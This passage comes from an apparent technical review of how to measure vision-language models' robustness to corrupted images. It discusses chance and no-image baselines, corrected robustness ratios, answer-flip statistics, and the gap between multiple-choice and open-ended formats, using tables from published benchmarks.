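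Neither benchmark reports both single-pass and circular scores at each severity. A researcher who runs the rotations can calculate both from the same replies, since the first pass is an ordinary single-pass test. Averages and majority votes require replies from all four passes, so the researcher would have to turn off early stopping and run every pass, even on images where the model fails the first.

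## What score remains when the image shows almost nothing?

If every photograph in a four-option test is blurred to a uniform grey, a model that guesses at random still scores about 25%. Most vision-language models score higher because they can read the question and the options. The score a model gets when the images carry no usable information is its floor. A score of 45% on corrupted images suggests that the model got information from them if its floor is 25%, but not if its floor is 45%.

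One candidate for the floor is the chance level, which a tester can calculate from the number of options. If question $q$ of $Q$ has $N_q$ options, uniform guessing scores on average

$$c=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{N_q}.$$

Random guessing is expected to score 25% if every question has four options, and more if some have fewer. *ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a framework for comparing vision-language models, reports random-choice scores of 27.57% on MMBench and 35.80% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, some with only two options.

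The other candidate is the no-image baseline. To get it, the tester removes the image, leaves the question and options unchanged, and runs the model again.

### What a model can do without the image

The no-image baseline is usually higher than chance. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two reasons, the first of which is general knowledge. A model that can't see the refrigerator in a video can still give the usual height of one. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, even though refusals counted as wrong.

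The second reason is that the test's answers follow patterns. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. In the depth questions of another benchmark, CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

The options themselves can provide clues. Distractors may be implausible, as in the question about a book's author, where only one name looked copied from a cover. The order of the options can also reveal the answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option test about volume, where guessing would get 20%. The options had a fixed layout, and the paper attributes such scores to cues from the answer's position.

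A no-image score close to chance doesn't prove that a test's text is free of clues. Brown and colleagues gave the text of two tests to Qwen2-7B, a language model without vision. On average it assigned the correct option a probability of 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, whose builders had selected questions that need the image. After the researchers trained it on part of each test, it scored 39.1% on the rest of VSI-Bench but only 29.5% on the rest of MMStar. A model whose training data resembles VSI-Bench could learn the same regularities, so testers have to measure the baseline for each model.

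### How much of the benefit of seeing is lost

VLM-RobustBench includes this measurement. Saxena and colleagues ran nine models on their MMBench and MMMU-Pro questions both without images and under the 133 corrupted settings, which consist of 42 corruptions at three severities and seven changes that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture. With $A_{\varnothing}$ for the no-image baseline, they define

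$$\text{Visual Gain}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\varnothing},\qquad \text{Relative Corruption Error}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corr}}}{\text{Visual Gain}}\times 100\%.$$

Visual Gain is the number of points the clean image adds to the score. Relative Corruption Error is the share of those points that a corruption removes. When this error is 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image.

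The name is easy to confuse with Relative CE, a measure in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early description of ImageNet-C. Relative CE divides the error that corruption adds to a classifier by the error that the same corruption adds to AlexNet, and it doesn't involve testing a model without images.

Subtracting each model's Visual Gain from its clean accuracy gives the no-image baselines. They range from 38.3% to 44.9% on MMBench and from 19.8% to 26.9% on MMMU-Pro, where chance is 10% with ten options. Text-only GPT-4's 2.9% on MMBench isn't comparable because it came from circular evaluation. The table shows two of the models. Each model's worst drop is its largest across the 133 settings. The "No image" and "Gain lost" columns are calculated from the published figures.

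| Model and benchmark | Clean | No image | Visual Gain (points) | Worst drop (points) | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMBench | 88.4% | 40.2% | 48.2 | 26.3 | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMMU-Pro | 31.5% | 24.4% | 7.1 | 7.4 | 104% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMBench | 89.1% | 38.3% | 50.8 | 31.7 | 62% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 41.0% | 26.8% | 14.2 | 12.3 | 87% |

Qwen3-VL-4B has higher relative robustness on MMMU-Pro, where it keeps 77% of its clean accuracy in the worst setting, than on MMBench, where it keeps 70%. But its Relative Corruption Error is far worse on MMMU-Pro. The worst corruption removes all the accuracy that the image added on MMMU-Pro, and slightly more than half of it on MMBench.

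At 104%, the corruption lowered the model's score by only 0.3 points more than removing the image did, though Saxena and colleagues describe corruptions above 100% as "truly adversarial". They report an MMMU-Pro sample of 532 questions, but a score of 31.5% isn't possible on 532 questions, and the clean scores and Visual Gains of all nine models fit a sample of 324. On 324 questions, the model gave 24 fewer correct answers with corrupted images and 23 fewer with no images. The safe conclusion is that the corrupted images were about as useful to the model as no images.

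Relative Corruption Error is generally unstable when Visual Gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B averages −6.8% on MMMU-Pro over all 133 settings, but this corresponds to an accuracy gain of only about half a point under corruption. Each of the two Molmo2 models loses at most 5.6 points on MMMU-Pro, which is less than half of the smaller model's Visual Gain but about three quarters of the larger model's.

Average Visual Gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The baselines suggest that the gap arises largely because these models answer far fewer questions correctly on MMMU-Pro even with a clean image, between 31% and 42% compared with 85% to 91% on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues conclude from the gap that MMMU-Pro lets models rely more on language. But if random choice scores 27.57% on their MMBench sample too, text alone raises scores roughly 10 to 17 points above chance on both benchmarks.

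### Why a floor flatters weak models

Relative robustness divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, and both include the points a model would get without seeing the image. If corruption makes the image useless and accuracy falls to this floor, $c$, the ratio is still $c/A_{\text{clean}}$. With a floor of 25%, the ratio can fall to 0.28 for a model that scores 90% on clean images, but only to 0.71 for one that scores 35%.

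The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 1:

$$A'=\frac{A-c}{1-c}.$$

If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, $A'$ is the share it knows. When we divide the corrected corrupted score by the corrected clean score, the factor $1-c$ cancels:

$$\frac{A'_{\text{corr}}}{A'_{\text{clean}}}=\frac{A_{\text{corr}}-c}{A_{\text{clean}}-c}.$$

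Shi and colleagues introduced this ratio in ChEF as Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice, with random choice as $c$. Relative Corruption Error is 100% minus this ratio, with the no-image baseline as $c$.

ChEF's results on ScienceQA show how much correcting for random choice can matter. Corruption lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 46.55% to 43.45% and Shikra's from 45.21% to 39.17%. The ratios of corrupted to clean accuracy are fairly close, at 0.93 and 0.87. Subtracting the random-choice accuracy of 35.80% from every score lowers the ratios to 0.71 and 0.36. ChEF corrupted the text as well as the images, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of image corruption.

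The corrected ratio is uninformative when a model already scores at or below chance on clean images. Kosmos-2 scored 34.60% on the clean ScienceQA questions and 35.48% on the corrupted ones, both below random choice. Subtracting chance from each score gives two negative numbers, and their ratio is 0.27, which could be mistaken for an ordinary poor result. Shi and colleagues flag this model's robustness figures as meaningless. They also list a robustness of 52.50% for InstructBLIP on MMBench, apparently a misprint, since the accuracies beside it give 74.6%.

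The correction also doesn't turn a multiple-choice score into an open-ended one, because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options. The reader of the blurred bus does neither. With options 48, 43, 152 and 6, the correction lowers this reader's score from 50% to 33%. With 48, 43, 46 and 40, the corrected score is 0%, although the same reader scores 10% on the open question.

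### Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL

Sui and colleagues report uncorrected relative robustness for 13 models on BENCH-C, whose questions they selected for being sensitive to corruption. Emu3 ranks fourth although it is the weakest of the 13 on clean images, and Qwen2.5-VL ranks last although it is the strongest. The next table shows the ratio recalculated with $c=25\%$ for five of the models. Ranks among all 13 are in brackets.

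| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | 40.0% | 0.91 (1st) | 0.79 (2nd) |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0% | 51.7% | 0.89 (3rd) | 0.81 (1st) |
| Emu3 | 35.2% | 31.1% | 0.88 (4th) | 0.60 (13th) |
| Gemma3 | 42.8% | 36.7% | 0.86 (7th) | 0.66 (12th) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.83 (13th) | 0.72 (7th) |

On clean images, Emu3 scores only about 10 points above the assumed floor, and it loses 4 of those points under corruption. Qwen2.5-VL scores almost 42 points above the floor and loses 11.5. SAIL-VL and Falcon2 stay near the top under both ratios, so the correction doesn't simply favor models with high clean scores.

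The 25% floor is an assumption, because Sui and colleagues write the number of options as $K$ without giving an average, but Emu3 has a lower ratio than Qwen2.5-VL for any floor above about 18%. If every question had five options, the floor would be 20% and the ratios would be 0.73 for Emu3 and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL. With a floor of 30%, which is possible if some questions have two or three options, they would be 0.21 and 0.69.

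Emu3's exact place is less certain, because its clean score is close to the floor, where the division magnifies small errors. With 849 questions, the standard error of its clean accuracy is about 1.6 points. If that accuracy were one standard error lower and the corrupted accuracy were the same, the corrected ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.60.

The correction doesn't change the order of the accuracy drops, because it divides them all by 0.75. Emu3's drop is still much smaller than Qwen2.5-VL's, 5.5 points compared with 15.3.

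### A removed image, a blank image or 1/*K*?

The choice of floor can change a result as much as the correction itself. In its worst setting on MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B loses 34% of its score above the floor if the floor is chance (10%), and all of that score if the floor is the model's no-image baseline (24.4%).

The chance level is the same for every model and needs no extra run, but a score measured from it includes credit for answers that don't depend on the image. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions built like those in VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Measured from chance, the model would appear to have become much better at seeing, although most of the improvement didn't require the videos.

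The no-image baseline removes that credit, but the baseline depends on how the tester words the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four options, without telling the models. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly, or 47.9%. Its accuracy fell when they told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. It scored higher with the first prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects and with the second in five.

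The researchers suggest that a model acting as if it had an image uses patterns in the test that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they haven't identified the mechanism. The first prompt matches a corruption test better, because testers don't normally tell a model that its image is useless.

Models don't always treat a blank image as empty. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given an entirely black image described a person washing dishes at a sink, and in another case two people in basketball jerseys.

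The possible floors can also differ widely. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) gives the accuracy of seven models on a possessive-word task under three conditions, and the results for four of the models are below.

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
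| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No condition always gives the lowest score. An unrelated image is the hardest to defend as a floor, because it can point to a wrong answer instead of providing no evidence. Ghahroodi, Hemmat and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on *MEENA (PersianMMMU)*, a set of Iranian school exam questions. It scored 43.5% with the right image, 26.7% with none and 12.1% with a wrong one. Gemini reported wrong images more often than the GPT-4o models did, which may partly explain the last score, because a reply that reports the mismatch doesn't answer the question.

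A badly damaged image differs from all three. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes/no questions was 94% with normal images, 78% at the stronger of two levels of black masking, and 50% without images. Without images, it answered "no" to every question, which was correct half the time.

The most direct floor for a curve of accuracy against severity would be the score at an extra severity level where nothing is recognisable, such as a blur so strong that it leaves one flat colour. The prompt, the presence of an image and the type of corruption would then match the rest of the test. The chance level and the no-image baseline would still be useful, because they show how accurate a model would be by guessing at random and by using the text alone.

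### Models that decline without an image

A no-image baseline can also be too low if a model refuses to answer. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, counts explicit refusals after the images are removed. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused every question about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting.

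If refusals count as wrong, Gemma's baseline on the spatial questions can't exceed 2.3%, however well it would have done by guessing. The low baseline inflates its Visual Gain and makes corruption look less harmful. For example, suppose two models score 80% on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones, and both could get 40% from the text alone. The first guesses when the image is missing, so its Visual Gain is 40 points and its Relative Corruption Error is 75%. The second declines every question without the image and scores 0%. Its Visual Gain is 80 points and its Relative Corruption Error 37.5%, so it appears twice as robust because it declined to guess about a missing image.

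Forcing an answer, for instance by comparing the probabilities of the letters, would make the two baselines comparable. Crediting each refusal with $1/K$ would help less, since with four options it gives the second model 25% rather than the 40% it could reach. The tester has to apply the same rule to the baselines and to the clean and corrupted images. Otherwise, a change in how refusals are scored would look like an effect of corruption.

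Saxena and colleagues' baselines probably contain few refusals. They asked the models for only a letter, and all nine models scored within seven points of one another on MMBench without images, which would be unlikely if some had refused often.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

A test builder can try to lower the floor instead of subtracting it, by deleting questions that don't need the image. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean method removes every question that at least one of the tested models answered correctly without the image. With three models, it reduced MMMU-Pro from 1,730 questions to 428.

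Many of the questions such a rule removes may be ones that models answered correctly by luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applies the same criterion to 2,280 multiple-choice questions and five models. For 61.0% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. If the five models had guessed independently at random, at least one would have been right on 69.9%, so the 61.0% figure is little evidence of how many questions can be answered from their text alone.

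Brown and colleagues compared their own filtering with random deletion. They removed 54% of VSI-Bench, choosing questions whose answers followed predictable patterns. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, the gap between its scores with and without the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points.

Filtering also changes the floor. B-Clean removes every question that any model used in the filtering answered correctly without the image, so those models all scored 0% without images on the questions that remain. A model that repeats those answers when an image doesn't help it has a floor of 0%, while one that makes a new random guess has a floor of $1/K$. On the 240 questions left from MicroVQA, a five-option test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images. This is below the chance level of 20%, so the usual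 correction would give it a negative score, even though it had answered none of these questions correctly without the images. Before using such a set for a corruption test, researchers would need to run the models without images again, preferably with the options in a new order.

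## Why can accuracy hold steady or rise as the image gets worse?

*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui et al., 2025), the first version of the BENCH-C paper, reports that the vision-language model Idefics3 answered 56.1% of the benchmark's 849 questions correctly on clean images. When the images had a light spatter added, like drops on a lens, it answered six more correctly. That net gain came from 25 answers that changed from wrong to right and 19 that changed from right to wrong.

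Accuracy can hold steady or rise while many individual answers change, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Some of the new correct answers may come from a better view of the image and others from luck, but accuracy counts them equally.

### Questions chosen because their answers change

Sui and colleagues started with about 4,000 questions from six benchmarks. Models gave the same answer to most of them whatever happened to the image, which made those questions of little use for testing robustness. So they used three small models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, to look for questions with unstable answers.

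For one small model and one corruption, let $\pi_k$ be the share of the five severity levels at which the model chose option $k$ of $K$. The instability of its answers is

$$\frac{1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2}{1-\frac{1}{K}}.$$

This score is 0 if the model always chose the same option and approaches 1 as its choices spread evenly across the options. A model that chose A at three levels, B at one and C at one would get 0.75 on a four-option question. Sui and colleagues averaged the score over the small models and all 19 corruptions, dropped questions that scored zero, and added a second score that favoured varied images and texts. They kept the questions whose combined score was above the mean.

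The instability score doesn't use the answer key, so it doesn't show why an answer changed. Corruption may have hidden a necessary detail, or the small model may have been guessing even on the clean image, so that any change in the pixels changed its answer. BENCH-C therefore probably contains more questions that models answer by guessing than an ordinary benchmark does, and the rates of answer change measured on it apply only to this selected set.

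Sui and colleagues then tested 13 larger models on 80,655 corrupted question-image pairs. Because the options stay in the same order, a model's preference for a letter can affect which option it switches to.

### Scoring the probabilities behind the answer

Accuracy depends only on which option came first. BENCH-C also uses the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that a model assigns to the options, rescaled to add up to 1. Normalised entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

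$$S=\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k}{\log K}.$$

It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equal. A second quantity measures the mismatch between confidence and correctness:

$$C=\big|\mathbf{1}[\hat y=y]-\max_k p_k\big|.$$

If a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9, $C$ is 0.1 when the answer is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ be the values on the corrupted image minus those on the clean one, so that $\Delta C$ is the confidence-correctness shift. The Robustness Alignment Score, or RAS, is then

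$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Higher is better. The first product penalises a model that becomes more certain while its mismatch grows, and the second penalises one that becomes less certain while its mismatch shrinks.

Here is an invented example with the bus whose number is 48.

| Image | 48 | 43 | 46 | 40 | $S$ | $C$ |
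|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.678 | 0.30 |
| Blurred | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.577 | 0.75 |

The model switches to 43 and becomes more certain, so $\Delta S=-0.101$ and $\Delta C=0.45$. The score is $-0.45-0.45\times0.101$, or about −0.50.

If a second question has the same two sets of probabilities in reverse, blur turns a confident wrong answer into a less confident right one. Accuracy over the two questions is unchanged, but the second question's RAS is only +0.40 because the formula penalises the drop in confidence, and the average is about −0.05. Random changes between right and wrong answers can therefore be enough to make the average RAS negative.

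RAS changes the ranking very little. Eight of the 13 models keep the rank they had under the accuracy drop, and none moves by more than two places. Most noticeably, Falcon2 falls from first to third and mPLUG-Owl3 rises from third to first.

RAS also uses the model's probabilities without correcting them, although they may be poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% probability, for example, aren't right about 80% of the time. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photographs with four options each. In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but the average probability of the words in the model's answers fell by only 0.057. Under the other five kinds of damage, accuracy never fell below 87%, perhaps because the distractors were randomly chosen dishes. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language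 Models* (2026) likewise reports a constant confidence of about 0.999 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQAv2. Both papers measured the probability of the written answer rather than of the options. If a model were equally certain of every option it chose, RAS would reduce to the change in accuracy.

If a commercial model doesn't provide these probabilities, a tester can ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of replies that choose each option, but ten replies give only a rough estimate.

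### What happens to right and wrong answers

Sui and colleagues sort each answer by whether it was correct on the clean image and whether it is correct on the corrupted one. The averages over the 13 models are as follows.

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 39.9% |
| Correct | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

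Accuracy falls by 7.2 points, from 51.9% to 44.7%, but 16.8% of the answers change between right and wrong. Wrong answers that become right offset 40% of the losses. A test limited to questions the model had already answered correctly would miss these gains. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, for example, measures blur on 100 questions that both of its models had answered correctly, so their accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

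Corrections become more common as severity increases, even though the image contains less information, because more severe corruption changes more answers. When a wrong answer changes, the new one may be right, and it can't score lower than the old one.

Suppose corruption makes a model re-answer a share $g$ of the questions by choosing at random among four options, and leaves its other answers unchanged. Then $3g/4$ of the initially correct answers become wrong, and $g/4$ of the initially wrong answers become right. An initial accuracy of 51.9% gives the following results.

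| Share answered afresh, $g$ | Turn wrong | Turn correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.3 | 11.7% | 3.6% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | 23.4% | 7.2% | 35.8% |
| 1.0 | 38.9% | 12.0% | 25.0% |

Gains and losses grow together, and accuracy falls because losses outnumber gains. In this model, $g$ stands for how much a corruption disturbs the answers, which doesn't have to match how bad the image looks. Saxena and colleagues found that visual severity only weakly predicts difficulty for models.

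### How many corrections could guessing explain?

The same model can be applied to the BENCH-C averages, though only as an illustration. About 23% of the initially correct answers became wrong (12.0 of 51.9). If random guessing caused all of these losses, then $3g/4=0.23$ and $g$ is about 0.31. Guessing should then correct $g/4$, or 7.7%, of the initially wrong answers, compared with the observed 10.0% (4.8 of 48.0).

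Guessing would therefore account for roughly three quarters of the corrections. The remainder, about 1.1% of all questions, may not be a real improvement. The calculation assumes four options per question, equally likely guesses, and the same $g$ for initially right and initially wrong answers. The last assumption is probably false, because a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers and so more likely to change them. If $g$ were 0.40 for the initially wrong answers, guessing alone would give the full 10.0%.

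The changes on MMBench at VLM-RobustBench's highest severity (6.3% of answers turned wrong, 1.8% turned right) support this suspicion. About 7% of the initially correct answers were lost, so under the equal-$g$ model only about 2.4% of the wrong ones should have been corrected. The actual share was between 12% and 20%, since the models got only 9% to 15% of the clean questions wrong. The wrong answers were probably much less stable than the right ones, as it is hard to believe that the severest corruptions gave models a better view of so many images they had failed on.

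The assumption about losses could also be wrong in the other direction. Blur may make an 8 look like a 3, so the model misreads 48 as 43 without guessing. Then $g$ is smaller, and guessing explains fewer of the corrections.

Researchers who have saved the answers could run a better test by measuring how often a model is right after it switches away from a wrong answer. If it picks randomly among the other three options, it should be right one time in three. A rate clearly above that would mean that something other than luck, such as surviving detail in the image or a clue in the text, guided the new answers. The published groups don't give this rate because the 43.2% that stayed wrong combine unchanged answers with switches to another wrong option.

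Following an answer through the severity levels also helps. Sui and colleagues distinguish transient corrections from persistent ones, and find that the probabilities support persistent corrections better. A lucky guess should usually be transient, because a new guess at the next level is right only a quarter of the time.

A model may stay correct as an image gets worse only because the correct answer is its default. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) adds noise to medical images until nothing is visible. Of 64 questions whose correct answer was "No", 34 were answered correctly at every noise level, compared with 3 of 64 whose correct answer was "Yes". A model that defaults to "No" would seem robust on a test where most of the correct answers are "No".

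### When can guessing raise the score?

Random guessing can soften a drop, but it rarely produces a rise. If the fresh answers are right with probability $b$ and clean accuracy is $A$, the expected change is

$$g(b-A).$$

If a model guesses blindly among four options, $b$ is 25%, so a model that scores above 25% on clean images should lose accuracy on average. The score can rise if the text or a default answer makes $b$ higher than $A$, which happens most easily with weak models on hard questions. But models don't always use the text well when the image is degraded. In *DarkQA* (2025), which tests models on darkened indoor scenes, some vision-language models scored lower at the darkest level than GPT-4 did from the text alone.

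Chance can also raise a score in a single run, even if the expected change is zero or negative. In BENCH-C, accuracy rose in 28 of the 247 combinations of model and corruption at the mildest severity. The largest gain was Falcon2's, after a slight increase in brightness. 40 of its answers went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong, a net gain of 11 questions, or 1.3 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends comparing results question by question, so that questions with the same result in both conditions cancel out. This leaves only 69 questions for Falcon2. If each were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{69}$, or about 8.3 questions. Falcon2's net gain of 11 questions is 1.3 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce, and the other 27 gains are even fewer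 standard deviations from zero.

If mild corruption had no effect, accuracy should have risen in nearly half of the 247 combinations. It rose in 11%, so even mild corruption usually does some harm. Small real benefits are still possible. Five models scored higher on images with spatter, and SAIL-VL-1.6 scored higher under seven corruptions. But those seven gains are all measured against the same clean score, so a few unlucky answers on the clean images would have produced several of them at once.

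Sui and colleagues also consider these gains illusory, partly because the average RAS was negative in all 28 cases. The counts of changed answers are better evidence, since random changes alone can make the average RAS negative. In eight of the 28 cases, the mismatch between confidence and correctness shrank on average.

### The visual quality paradox

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that some of these improvements are real. They applied noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to images from several benchmarks, and found that accuracy sometimes rose. The table compares MathVista, which requires mathematical reasoning, with TextVQA, whose open-ended questions require reading text in a photograph. Each range covers all five corruptions.

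| Model | MathVista, clean | MathVista, corrupted | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3% | 24.1–24.8% | 58.2% | 53.2–57.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5% | 25.2–30.7% | 63.8% | 51.5–62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6% | 52.9–61.6% | 77.9% | 54.2–73.7% |

On MathVista, corruption raised the scores of only the two models that scored low on clean images. Qwen2.5-VL, which solved most of the problems when the images were clean, never gained. On TextVQA, where a guess is unlikely to be right, every corruption lowered every model's score. These results are roughly what we would expect if weak models had little visual understanding to lose. Qwen3-VL-4B's slight average gain on MMMU-Pro, where its clean score was also low, fits this pattern.

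Xing and colleagues give no error bars. If the scores come from MathVista's usual test set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference is about 1.4 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so LLaVA-1.5's gains of up to 1.5 points could easily be noise. LLaVA-1.6's gain of 4.2 points in fog is three times the standard error and harder to dismiss, although it is one of the largest gains among more than 100 comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely.

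Other figures in the same results suggest that the scoring needs checking. On corrupted images that software had tried to restore, Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0.00% on ScienceQA's image questions for all five corruptions. A score that far below chance suggests that the replies or their extraction went wrong. LLaVA-1.5, also tested on restored images, scored exactly 31.0% on MMMU for all five corruptions.

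The paper's proposed explanation is that corruption removes distracting detail and makes the model focus. In LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image (the weights that determine how much each region affects the answer) generally became more concentrated as severity increased. But concentrated attention doesn't necessarily help, and snow and fog each lowered this model's accuracy on ScienceQA's image questions by more than a point. A more convincing test would compare questions whose answers changed from wrong to right with those whose answers changed from right to wrong, and check whether attention moved to the relevant region only in the first group.

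### When less detail does help

Detail can make some images harder to read. A number hidden in a field of coloured dots, for example, can be easier to see from a distance, when the dots merge. The system in *Less Detail, Better Answers* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect by shrinking an image to about 80 pixels, blurring or masking parts of it, and then asking Gemini 3 Pro about the result. On a set of colour-blindness pictures, accuracy rose from 15.5% without blur and visual enhancement to 28.9% with the full system. Several other models scored 0% on this set, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the gain.

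Blur may not account for the whole gain, because the full system also adjusts contrast and gives the model extra prompts. A test on V*Bench's questions about small details separates these parts better, and there, removing the image degradation lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 80.6%. However, the system blurred the areas that didn't matter to the question, whereas a corruption test blurs the whole image. The exact figures also need some caution, because the paper's text gives the overall score as 65.8% while its table gives 89.3%.

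Even changes that leave the picture's content alone can turn many wrong answers into right ones. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) enlarged images or surrounded them with white space. Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the questions wrong on the original images, but answered 77% of those correctly in at least one altered version. Schild and de Melo conclude that most of these errors were recoverable. However, a model that guessed at random each time among four options would also be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks also included yes/no and open questions, but answering correctly in one of several attempts is weak evidence that the model could have answered all along.

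A corruption test therefore needs a measure of how often answers change for no visual reason. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), for example, compared reordering the options with asking the same question again. Reordering clearly changed more answers than repetition did for only one model, gpt-6-luna. Researchers could likewise repeat each question with the clean image. If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, they could add a thin white border to the image instead. Suppose the border turned 4% of answers from wrong to right and a mild blur turned 5%. Most of the blur's apparent corrections would then not be evidence that blur had helped.

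## Do multiple-choice and open-ended scores of the same corrupted images agree?

The surest way to check whether the scores agree would be to ask each question about the same corrupted image with and without answer options, at several levels of corruption. Researchers have done parts of this. Several studies from 2026 asked the same models the same questions in both formats, but about uncorrupted images or videos. Other tests use both formats on corrupted images, but give the model a different task in each.

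### The gap on undamaged photographs

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about depth, orientation, size and other spatial features of everyday scenes. Each question has a four-option version and an open-ended version. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the open-ended answers, and its grades matched the majority of human annotators in 88% of the cases checked. Across 25 models, the format gap (multiple-choice accuracy minus open-ended accuracy) averaged 23.0 points. The gaps for individual models, calculated from the published scores, range from 11.9 to 31.6 points.

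Some gap is inevitable, because a model can guess among four options. If a model knew exactly the answers it gives in the open format and guessed at random on all other questions, its gap would be

$$\frac{1-A_{\text{open}}}{4}.$$

The last column of the table gives this value.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap (points) | Gap from guessing alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9% | 23.4% | 31.6 | 19.2 |
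| GPT-5-mini | 54.3% | 40.9% | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 31.6% | 9.6% | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.5% | 18.6% | 11.9 | 20.4 |
| People | 87.6% | 64.9% | 22.6 | 8.8 |

The models' open-ended scores average about 23%, so guessing alone would put their multiple-choice scores about 19 points higher. That would account for most of the 23-point average gap that Wasi and colleagues found, so the gap is less serious than it first looks.

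Individual models differ much more. InternVL3.5-72B and GPT-5-mini score almost the same on multiple choice but 17.6 points apart on the open questions. The options raise InternVL's score by about 12 points more than guessing would. It may recognise answers it can't produce, rule out weak distractors, or word its open answers in ways the judge rejects. Llama-3.2-11B gains less from the options than a random guesser would, perhaps because it tends to pick certain distractors or often fails to give a readable choice.

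People lost almost as many points as the average model when the options were removed, and guessing explains less than half of their loss. They presumably understood the photographs equally well in both formats. The open questions may leave more room for reasonable answers that differ from the reference, and the options may show people what kind of answer is expected. A score gap between the formats is therefore weak evidence that a model is exploiting the options.

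A model can also do better without options. On orientation questions, Llama-3.2-11B scored 20.3% with options and 22.3% without, and on questions about size and scale, o4-mini scored 40.9% with options and 44.1% without. Wasi and colleagues attribute such cases to badly designed distractors. Llama's 20.3% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which could result from bad distractors or from many non-answers. Wasi and colleagues excluded three other models from the multiple-choice test because these refused too often.

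Training can raise one score much more than the other. After Wasi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40% of the questions, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 11 points with answer options and by 1 point without them. But the model started at 25.6% with options and 34.4% without, and in the main results it scored 41.4% and 12.9%. The difference in gains is hard to trust until somebody explains this mismatch.

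### What happens when a judge grades the open answers

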